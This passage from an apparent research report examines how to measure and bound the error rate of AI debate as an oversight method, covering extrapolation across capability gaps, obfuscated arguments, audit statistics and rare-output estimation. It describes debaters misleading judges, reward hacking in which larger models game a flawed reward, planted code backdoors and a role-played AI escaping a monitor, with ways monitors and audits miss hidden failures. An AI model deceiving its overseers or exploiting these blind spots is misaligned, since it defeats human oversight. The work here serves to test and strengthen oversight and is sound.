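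The company also has to keep the reference answers out of the rewards. Zhou calls such a held-out check a hidden anchor. If the company uses the check to choose which version of the model to keep, it should measure that version again on unused questions.

The debaters in the test should have had at least as much training as those in real use. If the proposer is still getting better at winning during the test, $f$ may rise further. To check whether their debaters were still improving, Kenton and colleagues had each version debate slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The proposer stopped making consistent progress about 40% of the way through training, and the critic after about 25%.

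Telling a model to be dishonest does not replace this training. When Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give wrong answers, it obeyed at first but soon learned in training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, probably because that was an easier way to win. To learn how high $f$ could go, testers could train a separate copy of the model and reward it only for wrong answers that the judge accepts. The critic should also train against this copy, because otherwise it would be unprepared for a model practiced at deception.

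All of these measurements used questions with known answers, mostly mathematics and programming problems. A model trained mainly on research proposals might learn ways of persuading the judge that never appear in its solutions to mathematics problems. In that case, $f$ could rise on the target questions while the test showed no change. For questions without clear answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest replacing the known answer with the verdict of a stronger AI judge kept out of training. Such a judge could catch mistakes that the training judge misses, but outside judges can also become easier to fool, as happened with Zhou's jury.

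## Extrapolating from easier questions and smaller capability gaps

The target questions may be harder than any question with a known answer, and future debaters may be further ahead of the judge than the debaters in any test. Testers can try to allow for this by measuring how the error rate changes with difficulty and continuing the trend. The procedure has four steps:

1. They choose a scale, such as the difficulty of the questions or the capability gap, which is how far the debaters' ability exceeds the judge's.
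2. They measure the error rate at several points on the scale, using questions with reference answers.
3. They fit a curve to the results.
4. They estimate where the target questions lie on the scale and read off the curve's value there.

Extrapolation requires error rates on the target questions to follow the same curve as those on the test questions, but the rates themselves can differ. Fitting separate curves for false acceptances and false rejections is safer, because the two can follow different trends.

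### Measuring difficulty and ability

One measure of difficulty is the solve rate, the share of attempts that reach the right answer. Zhou and colleagues had a varied group of models attempt each problem 64 times and averaged the results. A solve rate requires a reference answer, which most target questions lack, but Zhou and colleagues report that their findings also held with a difficulty estimate that doesn't need one. A bigger drawback is that a question slightly beyond every available model has the same solve rate, zero, as one far beyond them.

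Human time does not have this limit. Testers can time skilled people on some questions and ask experts to estimate the time for the rest. But some tasks take days only because they contain many routine steps, each easy to check. For obfuscated arguments, the length of the shortest known refutation is probably a better guide to difficulty than the time needed to find the answer.

Solve rates can also measure the capability gap, but a smaller gap doesn't always mean that the judge accepts fewer wrong answers. In the logic-puzzle debates of Elasky and colleagues, the Gemini debater solved 62.5% of the puzzles on its own and its judge solved 12.5%, a gap of 50 points. The Claude debater solved 60.5% and its judge 28.8%, a gap of about 32 points, but the Claude judge accepted more than twice as large a share of the wrong answers as the Gemini judge did.

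One reason is that solving a problem and checking a solution are different skills. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, step by step. The share of steps on which a model agreed with human annotators was usually higher than the share it had written correctly. *Hard2Verify* concludes that checking tends to be easier than solving, but the result shows only that the models usually did better than they would have by approving every step. A model that approved every step would agree with the annotators on exactly the correct ones, so its two scores would be equal.

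The debaters' capability is hard to measure too. Carro and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy on the topic before the debate but did not report the debaters' accuracy. A debater that defends a false statement also needs skills other than accuracy, since it has to argue persuasively and consistently against the answer it would otherwise give.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, reduce ability to one number based on wins and losses. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI responses. These ratings have no upper limit, so future models can go on the same scale. However, a model may be rated above its ability because people like its style. Human judges have no Chatbot Arena rating, so testers need another way to place them on the scale.

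### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games between a Guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and a usually more capable Houdini, which tries to defeat it:

| Game | Guard | Houdini | Trend as general ability rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers, who try to identify a hidden killer | The killer | Both improved, Guards faster |
| Debate | The judge | The debaters | Guards improved, Houdinis stayed about level |
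| Backdoor Code | A reviewer, who looks for a hidden flaw in a program | A programmer, who plants a flaw that passes the existing tests | Both improved, Houdinis faster |
| Wargames | A monitor in a role-played scenario | An AI that tries to escape | Guards improved, Houdinis stayed about level |

For each game, they gave every model one rating as a Guard, $E_G$, and another as a Houdini, $E_H$. The Guard's chance of winning is

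$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings mean an even chance. If the Houdini's rating is 400 points higher, the Guard wins about 9% of the time.

They then related skill at each game to general ability $g$, the Chatbot Arena rating. They proposed a curve with three parts:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

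Below $g_1$, a model cannot really play the game. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each extra point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points of skill. Above $g_2$, extra ability does not help because the model already plays as well as possible.

In the debate game, debaters defended opposing answers for three rounds before a judge that could not see the source text. Engels and colleagues drew 20 questions from each of four datasets. On TruthfulQA, the main dataset, stronger models were better judges, but stronger debaters did not mislead the judge more often. This is encouraging, but a stronger debater also argues better for the correct answer, which may offset its skill at defending the wrong one. On BoolQ, another of the datasets, stronger models were hardly better than weaker ones in either role.

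The paper then uses the fitted curves to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with an 80% chance each have a 64% chance together. When the final model was 400 points above the first overseer, debate had the highest success rate of the four games, at only 51.7%. In a single debate, a judge choosing randomly between two answers would be right 50% of the time.

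The 51.7% figure is an extrapolation. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap in the experiment was 274 points. The experiments ended in April 2025, and much stronger models have come out since, so testers may now be able to measure a gap of 400 points directly. Twenty questions is also a small sample. If a judge's true success rate against one debater model is 50%, the result from 20 debates could easily fall between about 30% and 70%. Pooling many pairs of models reduces this noise, but the estimate still depends on the same 20 questions.

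### Choosing a curve

Suppose testers measure error rates of 2%, 4% and 8% at gaps of 100, 200 and 300 Elo points, and want to estimate the error rate at 600. A straight line fitted to these measurements rises by 3 percentage points for every 100 Elo points and reaches about 17% at a gap of 600.

A logistic curve assumes instead that the log-odds of an error rise in a straight line with the gap $x$:

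$$\ln\frac{e}{1-e} = a + bx.$$

Fitting it to the same points gives $a = -4.62$ and $b = 0.00725$. At a gap of 600, the log-odds are about $-0.27$, or an error rate of 43%.

Other curves fit just as well. The measured rates double with every 100 points, and continued doubling would give 64%. Testers might also argue that a judge choosing between two answers can always guess, so the curve should level off at 50%. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a post by the Engels team about their study, says that the Guard's chance of winning quickly decays to zero once the gap passes about 1,000 points. In a single debate between two answers, that would mean the debaters mislead the judge almost every time. A logistic curve that levels off at 50% gives a lower error rate at 600 than the ordinary one:

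| Curve | Gap of 300 | Gap of 400 | Gap of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 7.7% | 10.7% | 17% |
| Logistic, levels off at 50% | 8.0% | 14.4% | 32% |
| Logistic | 8.0% | 15.2% | 43% |
| Doubling every 100 points | 8.0% | 16.0% | 64% |

Within the measured range, these curves differ by less than one percentage point. With 1,000 debates at each gap, the margin of error on the 4% figure is about 1.2 points, so the testers cannot tell from the data which curve is right. Even if they knew that the ordinary logistic curve was correct, the 95% interval for the error rate at a gap of 600 would run from about 25% to 64%.

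Engels and colleagues chose between simpler and more complicated versions of their curve with the Akaike information criterion:

$$\text{AIC} = 2(k - \ln \hat L).$$

Here $k$ is the number of fitted parameters and $\hat L$ is the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve. A lower value is better, so a more complicated curve is preferred only if its fit improves enough to offset the extra parameters. But the criterion uses only the measured points, so it cannot show whether the curve changes direction beyond them.

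### When obfuscation starts suddenly

All four curves in the example are smooth. But obfuscated arguments may become possible only above some level of ability or difficulty, and data from below that level would then contain no sign of them.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose each false argument has one flawed step and the critic has time to check 100 steps. The judge rejects an argument if the critic finds the flaw and accepts it otherwise. For an argument with $N$ steps, the false acceptance rate is then

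$$f = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{100}{N}\right).$$

$f$ is zero with 25, 50 or 100 steps, but 50% with 200 steps and 90% with 1,000. Testers who had measured only the three shortest lengths would have no reason to expect $f$ to rise.

The theory of debate also suggests that some failures could appear only above a threshold of problem size and debater capability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that in existing recursive debate protocols, a dishonest debater can use a strategy that takes little compute but forces the honest debater to solve an intractable problem. If the problem is small enough, the honest debater can still solve it by brute force, and the dishonest debater has to be capable enough to find the strategy in the first place. Michael and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from transcripts whether debaters have missed such a strategy, because a reader would have to come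 up with it and guess whether it would have worked.

Other errors may become rarer as debaters get closer to being able to obfuscate, because better critics find more ordinary flaws. Suppose the error rate falls from 8% to 4% to 2% over three levels of ability. Extrapolating the trend gives 1% at the next level, but if obfuscated arguments begin to win on 10% of questions there, the actual error rate will be about 11%.

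Sudden changes of this kind have happened in reinforcement learning. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained models of different sizes on nine flawed rewards. In one simulation, a model controlled cars trying to merge onto a highway. The goal was to shorten the average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller models let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger models stopped them on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left their passengers stuck.

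In four of the nine cases, the model's behavior changed and its true performance dropped sharply once it passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends will not catch every case of reward hacking. They studied fairly small models in simulated environments, so four in nine is not an estimate of how often debate would fail this way.

Debate may also help only judges who meet a minimum standard of ability, as Irving and Askell proposed in 2019, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. If so, a curve fitted to judges below that standard would miss the improvement above it. Zhou and colleagues found that the benefit of a more capable checker varied with problem difficulty. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, checking accuracy rose steadily with the checker's ability to solve problems. On hard problems, it leveled off at around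 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

Testers may be able to measure how capable a debater must be to build obfuscated arguments. People built such arguments about physics in 2020, so the ability required is not superhuman, at least in that field. Testers could have increasingly capable red teams try to do the same on questions with known answers, and record the level of ability at which a team first succeeds.

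Testers can also track quantities that change before the error rate does. In the model above, the critic uses 25%, 50% and then 100% of its checking time as the arguments grow from 25 to 100 steps. No wrong answer gets through at any of these lengths, but the trend shows that the critic would run out of time on longer arguments.

### Judge ability or capability gap

A curve over capability gaps also assumes that failures depend on the gap and not just on the judge's ability. Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the model being trained. As evidence, they found that the model exploited the judge sooner when the judge was weakened further. But weakening a judge both lowers its ability and widens the gap, so this result does not show which change led to the earlier exploitation.

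If the error rate depends only on the judge's ability, it will stay the same for a given judge however strong the debaters become. If it depends on the gap between the debaters' ability and the judge's, it will rise with every new generation of debaters unless the judge improves as well.

Wang tried to separate the two explanations in the training experiments that didn't use debate. Wang measured a judge's ability by AUC, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Most judges were stronger than the models they assessed, so a larger gap here means a larger advantage for the judge.

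In one comparison, a Qwen2.5-3B judge assessed the smaller model and a Qwen2.5-7B judge assessed the larger one. The 3B judge had the larger advantage over its model but the lower AUC, 0.844 compared with 0.873. If the capability gap determined how soon a judge's false acceptance rate rose, the 3B judge's rate should have risen no sooner than the 7B judge's. Instead, it rose 30% of the way from its starting value to 100% about 2.6 times sooner, and it ended up much higher. A second pair of judges showed the same pattern.

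Across the 12 combinations of model and judge, models tended to exploit judges less deeply when the judges had a higher AUC (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the gap was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. But the interval for the difference between the two correlations reached zero, so Wang could not statistically distinguish the explanations. The experiment also provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the debaters, because only one judge was smaller than the model it assessed, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did.

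The judge's ability cannot be the whole explanation. As Zhou and colleagues found, the same checker can accept far more of a strong model's wrong answers than of a weaker model's. Testers can allow for both influences by rating the debaters' ability $D$ and the judge's ability $J$ separately:

$$\ln\frac{e}{1-e} = a + bD - cJ.$$

Only the gap matters if $b = c$, and only the judge's ability matters if $b = 0$. For a single debate, the curves of Engels and colleagues imply an equation of this form wherever skill rises steadily with general ability. Their debaters' ratings stayed about level on TruthfulQA, so $b$ was close to zero there. This suggests that a 400-point gap would cause more errors with a weak judge than with a strong one, so a success rate for "a gap of 400" would be incomplete without the judge's ability.

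To estimate $b$ and $c$, testers need to pair several debater models with several judges. If they always pair stronger debaters with stronger judges, they cannot tell how much each contributes.

### Testing an extrapolation

Testers can check an extrapolation by holding out the hardest level for which they have reference answers. They fit the curve to the easier levels, use it to predict the error rate at the held-out level, and compare the prediction with the measured rate.

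In the Elo example, researchers could fit the curves to gaps of 100 to 300 and test them on a gap of 400. Suppose 1,000 debates at a gap of 400 produce 150 wrong verdicts, an error rate of 15% with a 95% interval from about 13% to 17%. The straight line's prediction of 10.7% is too low. The other three curves pass the test, but their predictions for a gap of 600 range from 32% to 64%. A successful prediction 100 points beyond the fitted data is therefore weak support for a prediction 300 points beyond it.

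Testers can check extrapolation across larger capability gaps by using weaker AI judges in place of people. There may be no debaters 600 points ahead of human judges yet, but a small, old model may already trail today's best debaters by that much. The testers could fit a curve to that judge's error rates at gaps of up to 300 points, predict its error rate at 600, and use reference answers to check the prediction. They could then repeat the test with more capable judges. If the same type of curve keeps predicting error rates well as the judges improve, it is more likely to do so for people too.

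Human judges may still differ from the AI models that stand in for them. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, reading debates made people more accurate but did not reliably help weaker AI judges. Testers should therefore also run debates with human judges at the capability gaps they can measure, and check that the results fit the same curve as those from AI judges.

They should also choose the curve before they see the held-out results, since anyone who tries enough curves will find one that fits. Wang did this when testing ways to predict how deeply a model would exploit a judge, first comparing eight candidate measures on the first eight combinations of model and judge. The selected measure, based on how the judge's scores related to correctness, had a correlation of 0.95 with the outcome, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then locked the formulas and trained a model against three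 new judges.

The selected measure's predictions for the new judges were off by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.10 for AUC. It also put two of the three judges in the wrong order, while AUC ranked all three correctly. A random ranking of three judges is right one time in six, so Wang considered the test inconclusive. Still, it is an example of how a measure that fits known cases best can lose its advantage on new ones.

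A successful test is evidence that a type of curve works when extrapolated over a similar distance, for similar questions and debaters. It does not directly predict how often a model trained on the verdicts will be wrong, because a few wrong verdicts in training can cause disproportionately many mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* describes some learning problems in which the best deterministic learner makes $d$ mistakes in total with a perfect judge, but at least proportional to $d \times k$ mistakes when the judge gives $k$ wrong verdicts. These are worst cases, and ordinary training may be less sensitive to wrong verdicts.

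A successful test also cannot rule out a threshold beyond the held-out level. If obfuscated arguments begin to work at a capability gap of 500, an extrapolation from 300 to 450 can succeed even though one from 450 to 600 can fail.

Using weaker judges widens the gap without making the debaters more capable, so it does not solve this problem. If building obfuscated arguments in some field takes more ability than any current model has, tests with today's debaters will not reveal such arguments, however weak the judge. Testing for them requires stronger debaters, so the company can repeat the hold-out test with each new model. Before running any debates with the new model, it can predict the error rate from its existing curve. It can then measure the actual rate on questions with known answers. If the measured rate is much higher than predicted, the company should stop relying on the curve for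 its target questions.

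## Statistical bounds on failures that are rare or missed

Suppose experts audit a random sample of debates and find no wrong verdicts. The error rate could still be above zero, because errors may be too rare to show up in the sample or too well hidden for the experts to notice. The highest plausible error rate depends on the sample size and, if the experts miss some errors, on the share they catch.

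### The rule of three

Start with auditors who recognize every wrong verdict. If the error rate is $e$, the chance that all $n$ audited verdicts are correct is $(1-e)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean audit would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05, \qquad e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 3,000 audits find no errors, they support an error rate of at most 0.1%. Supporting a rate of at most 0.01% takes 30,000 audits with no errors, which at an hour per debate is about 15 years of full-time work for one person.

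Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a side effect never appears in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators now expect companies to apply it.

If the audit finds $k$ errors, the upper bound $u$ is the error rate at which finding $k$ or fewer would have a 5% chance:

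$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

For 3,000 audits, this gives:

| Errors found | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% |

For a two-sided interval, testers use 2.5% in place of 5%. They also calculate a lower limit, the error rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of finding $k$ or more errors. Statisticians call the result the exact binomial or Clopper-Pearson interval. For three errors in 3,000 audits, it runs from 0.02% to 0.29%.

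These bounds assume that the company runs one audit and accepts the result. Suppose the true error rate is 0.1%, and after each failed audit the company makes a change that doesn't affect that rate, then audits 3,000 new debates. Each audit has a 5% chance of finding no errors, so the company has a 40% chance of at least one clean audit in ten attempts. It should report all the attempts, not just the last one.

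### When the auditors miss errors

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. Veterinary researchers often need to show that a population of animals is free of a disease, so their formulas account for how thorough the search was. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that absolute proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* gives the probability of a positive result when a test misses some cases and raises some false alarms.

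The same calculation works for debate. Let $d$ be the auditors' detection rate, and suppose they raise no false alarms. A random audit then reveals an error with probability $ed$, so the chance of a clean result is $(1-ed)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$e \approx \frac{3}{nd}.$$

| Detection rate ($d$) | Bound from 3,000 clean audits | Clean audits needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 3,000 |
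| 50% | 0.2% | 6,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 30,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 3 million |

Improving audits enough to raise $d$ from 10% to 50% tightens the bound as much as auditing five times as many debates, so it would be worth spending up to five times as long on each debate.

The bound requires a lower limit on $d$. Clean audits show only that the product $ed$ is small, which could mean that errors are rare or that the auditors can't see them. A million clean audits put $ed$ below about 0.0003%, but if $d$ could be zero, they put no limit on $e$.

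An average detection rate can hide this problem. Suppose the auditors catch 90% of ordinary errors but no obfuscated arguments. After 3,000 clean audits, ordinary errors affect at most about 0.11% of debates, and after 3 million, at most about 0.00011%. Neither bound applies to how often obfuscated arguments win. Testers who measured $d = 90\%$ on ordinary planted flaws would wrongly apply the 0.11% bound to both kinds of error.

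Even without obfuscation, testers usually know $d$ only roughly. If the auditors found 5 of 50 planted flaws, the best estimate of $d$ is 10%, but the lower end of its 95% interval is 3.3%. To keep 95% confidence in the final result, the testers should allow a 2.5% chance of error in $d$ and another 2.5% in the audit, which changes the 3 in the formula to 3.7. The bound from 3,000 clean audits is then $3.7/(3{,}000 \times 0.033)$, or about 3.7%, instead of the 1% they would get by treating the 10% estimate as exact.

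A clean record can be misleading. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's AI agent for ordering food and drinks, which was already in use. An automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, which by the rule of three would suggest a failure rate below 3%. But people who reviewed the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. Because the gate caught none of the 23, Zhang and colleagues calculate that its detection rate was at most 13%. That rate could have been zero, so the gate's record puts no upper bound on the failure rate.

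This happened because the gate reacted only to crashes and violations of a few fixed rules. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI judge behind the gate noted a suspected bug in 125, but none of these notes affected the gate. The company could fix this by connecting the notes to the gate.

### Correcting for known mistakes

Most automated checks also raise false alarms. Let $h$ be the share of correct verdicts that a check flags. The total share it flags is then

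$$q = ed + (1-e)h,$$

and solving for the error rate gives

$$e = \frac{q-h}{d-h}.$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. The earlier formula for experts who make mistakes is the special case where $d = 1-r$ and $h = r$. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same equation for the failure rate of AI systems and notes that the check must do better than guessing, meaning that $d$ must exceed $h$.

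Suppose an AI checker flags 6% of verdicts, and earlier tests found that it flags 60% of wrong verdicts ($d$) and 4% of correct ones ($h$). The estimated error rate is $(0.06-0.04)/(0.60-0.04)$, or 3.6%. An error of one percentage point in $h$ shifts this estimate by nearly two points, to 1.8% if $h$ is really 5% and to 5.3% if it is 3%.

This makes the correction unreliable for very rare errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar comments. On labeled examples, the AI classifier recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, which puts $h$ at about 3.2%. If a debate checker had the same accuracy and the error rate were 0.1%, it would flag about 3.3% of verdicts, compared with 3.2% if there were no errors. But 3 false alarms in 94 examples are compatible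 with any $h$ from about 0.7% to 9%, a range far too wide to detect that difference.

The corrected rate can be negative when there are few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies the correction to an AI judge that checked whether recommended items appeared in a catalog. For one catalog, people had labeled only three items as missing, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

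*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing the labels between correct and wrong verdicts to narrow the confidence interval. When errors are rare, most labels should go to correct verdicts, because random error in $h$ affects nearly every debate, while random error in $d$ affects only the few with wrong verdicts. But a biased value of $d$ still distorts the estimate, as it does in error seeding.

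When a check flags nothing, the formula fails for the same reason that clean audits cannot make up for an unknown $d$. Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can recover the true rate from zero flags alone. Where the company's gate did flag something, they estimate the true defect rate was three to six times the flagged rate.

Using another model's $d$ and $h$ can reverse a conclusion. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a test in which Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Without correction, the judge's verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma, for which the difference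 between $d$ and $h$ was only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

### Combining many cheap labels with a few true ones

Prediction-powered inference avoids borrowed error rates. Testers run a cheap check on all $N$ target debates and have experts audit a random $n$ of them. The experts' results then correct the check's overall flag rate:

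$$\hat e = \bar y_n + \lambda\,(q_N - q_n).$$

Here $\bar y_n$ is the share of audited debates whose verdicts the experts found wrong, $q_N$ is the share of all debates that the check flagged, and $q_n$ is the share of audited debates that it flagged. The basic method sets $\lambda$ to 1. A refined version, PPI++, chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the check is uninformative, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the experts' result alone.

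Suppose a checker flags 4% of 100,000 verdicts. Experts audit 1,000 at random and find 20 wrong, or 2%. The checker had flagged 45 of the 1,000, including 14 of the 20 wrong ones. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $2\% + 4\% - 4.5\% = 1.5\%$, but its standard error is 0.60 percentage points, larger than the 0.44 points from the expert audits alone. The checker's 31 false alarms add more noise than its 14 correct flags remove. The standard error is smallest at $\lambda \approx 0.30$, where it is 0.40 points and the estimate is 1.85%. Matching that precision without the checker would take about 1,250 expert audits.

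This saving is modest, and it can be even smaller when the AI judge is weak. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 68% of comparisons between chatbot responses. The paper's method trains a classifier to find the comparisons where the AI's labels are more likely to match people's, and uses the AI's labels only for those.

In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. The true lead was 4.8 points, which fell outside the estimate's interval of 5.9 to 23.7. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* still recommends PPI++ over the Rogan-Gladen correction when testers can label each model's answers separately, but advises caution about every estimate when the judge is this poor.

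Prediction-powered inference also needs some errors in the experts' sample. If the experts find none, the data give no evidence that the checker's flags are related to errors, and the best $\lambda$ appears to be 0. The estimate and its standard error are then both zero, which clearly understates the uncertainty. Testers should use the $3/n$ bound instead. If an obfuscated argument fools the experts, they label the wrong verdict as correct, so the correction leaves that error out of the estimate.

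### Auditing suspicious debates more often

If testers can tell which debates are suspicious, they can audit more of those and reweight the results. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the testers audit debate $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if its verdict is wrong and 0 otherwise. The estimated error rate is

$$\hat e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{audited}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

An error counts for more if the testers were less likely to audit the debate it occurred in. Suppose a checker flags 500 of 10,000 debates as suspicious. The testers audit half of those and find 50 errors, so each counts twice. They also audit 5% of the other 9,500 debates and find one error, which counts 20 times. The estimated error rate is $(50 \times 2 + 1 \times 20)/10{,}000$, or 1.2%. Dividing the 51 errors by the 725 audits would give 7%.

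The standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for 725 audits chosen completely at random. Veterinary researchers use a similar approach. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* covers sample sizes for both representative and risk-based sampling.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the debates that looked fine. Even if the testers had found no errors in the 475 of these they audited, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their error rate at 0.63%, or about 60 wrong verdicts. Debates decided by obfuscated arguments may well be in this group, since the checker may see nothing wrong with them. The formula leaves out errors in any group the testers never audit.

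Testers also have to record the probabilities they used, especially if they change them during the audit. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on prediction-powered AI evaluation assumes testers choose cases without regard to earlier results. It develops a ranking method that doesn't make this assumption.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

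Some failures are too rare to measure with a practical number of random trials. With $k$ observed failures, the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so reducing it to 10% requires about 100 failures. If the probability of failure is one in a billion, that takes about 100 billion trials. Researchers have tried to reduce the number of trials needed by making failures more frequent and correcting for the change, or by extrapolating from near-failures.

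The first approach, called importance sampling, uses the same reweighting as the audits. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the original system produces the case $x$, and $R(x)$ its probability under an altered system that fails more often. Then

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim R}\left[\frac{P(x)}{R(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ is a failure}\}\right].$$

Suppose an altered debater wins with a false argument in one debate out of 10, and is 1,000 times more likely than the original debater to make each of those winning arguments. The original then wins this way in about $0.1/1{,}000$ of debates, or one in 10,000.

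In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested both approaches on small language models. They estimated how often random text would make a model choose a particular next word or word fragment. Using about 4 billion samples, they measured the true probabilities at between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so random sampling would have produced the event rarely, if at all.

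The importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the target output more likely. The main extrapolation method split each of the model's internal states into two parts and recombined the parts from different inputs. With $n$ real inputs, this gives $n^2$ artificial states, but it assumes the two parts are independent. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation overall, and both beat random sampling.

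Importance sampling works only if the search can find failures. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, but treating the output as random gives an easy estimate of its probability. Something similar could happen in debate if the testers know that winning false arguments exist but can't find any.

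Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the 2024 methods and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their own method moves toward the event in stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing from one stage to the next. It was less biased, but it relies on an assumed distribution of the model's internal states. In tuning, the error score was typically five times higher with a normal distribution than with one in which extreme values are more common. Some severe underestimates remained, which Parulekar and Liu traced to a poor fit at the extreme values.

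More recent importance sampling methods apply to whole responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, adjusted models' internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then reweighted the results. They could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random sampling. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, changed the model's weights instead. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling. The events in that comparison were appearances of particular words or word fragments, which a program can recognize with certainty.

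*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that uses no samples, but it applies to simple networks with random weights, not trained language models.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues warn that the usual signs of a stable estimate can look good even when the altered model never produces some of the failures. Suppose the original debater wins one debate in 10,000 with ordinary false arguments and one in 100 with obfuscated ones. If the altered debater almost never writes obfuscated ones, the estimate will probably be one in 10,000, about 100 times too low.

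These methods also require someone or something to recognize each failure. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their AI judge can make mistakes and that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful outputs that the judge misses. For debate, testers can identify failures by using questions with reference answers, but they must again assume that those questions are representative.

### Forecasting the worst question

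Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a curve to forecast how badly a model would fail on the worst of many queries. They measured the probability $p$ that each query would produce a given harmful behavior, then converted it to a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

For many distributions, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it.

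In debate, $p$ would be the probability of a wrong verdict on a particular question. Suppose the line passes through 0.1% for the worst of 100 questions and 1% for the worst of 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions then multiplies $-\ln p$ by two-thirds, so the forecast is about 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 questions and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

In their misuse experiments, 86% of forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for spotting large risks but too imprecise for a tight bound. The ten highest scores also vary by chance from one test to the next. The researchers did not study what happens when queries in real use differ from those in the test.

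The forecast assumes that the worst questions follow the same pattern as the less bad ones. Suppose one question in 10,000 allows an obfuscated argument that always wins. A test of 1,000 questions has about a 10% chance of including such a question. If it doesn't, the fitted line doesn't reflect it, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 questions is still 13% when the true value is almost certainly 100%.

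### Clustered and deliberately chosen failures

The rule of three also assumes that each audit is an independent draw from the debates the company cares about. Suppose the testers pick 100 topics at random and audit 30 debates on each. If one obfuscated argument works for every question on a topic, 30 clean debates on that topic are no more informative than one. The 3,000 audits then count as only 100, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%.

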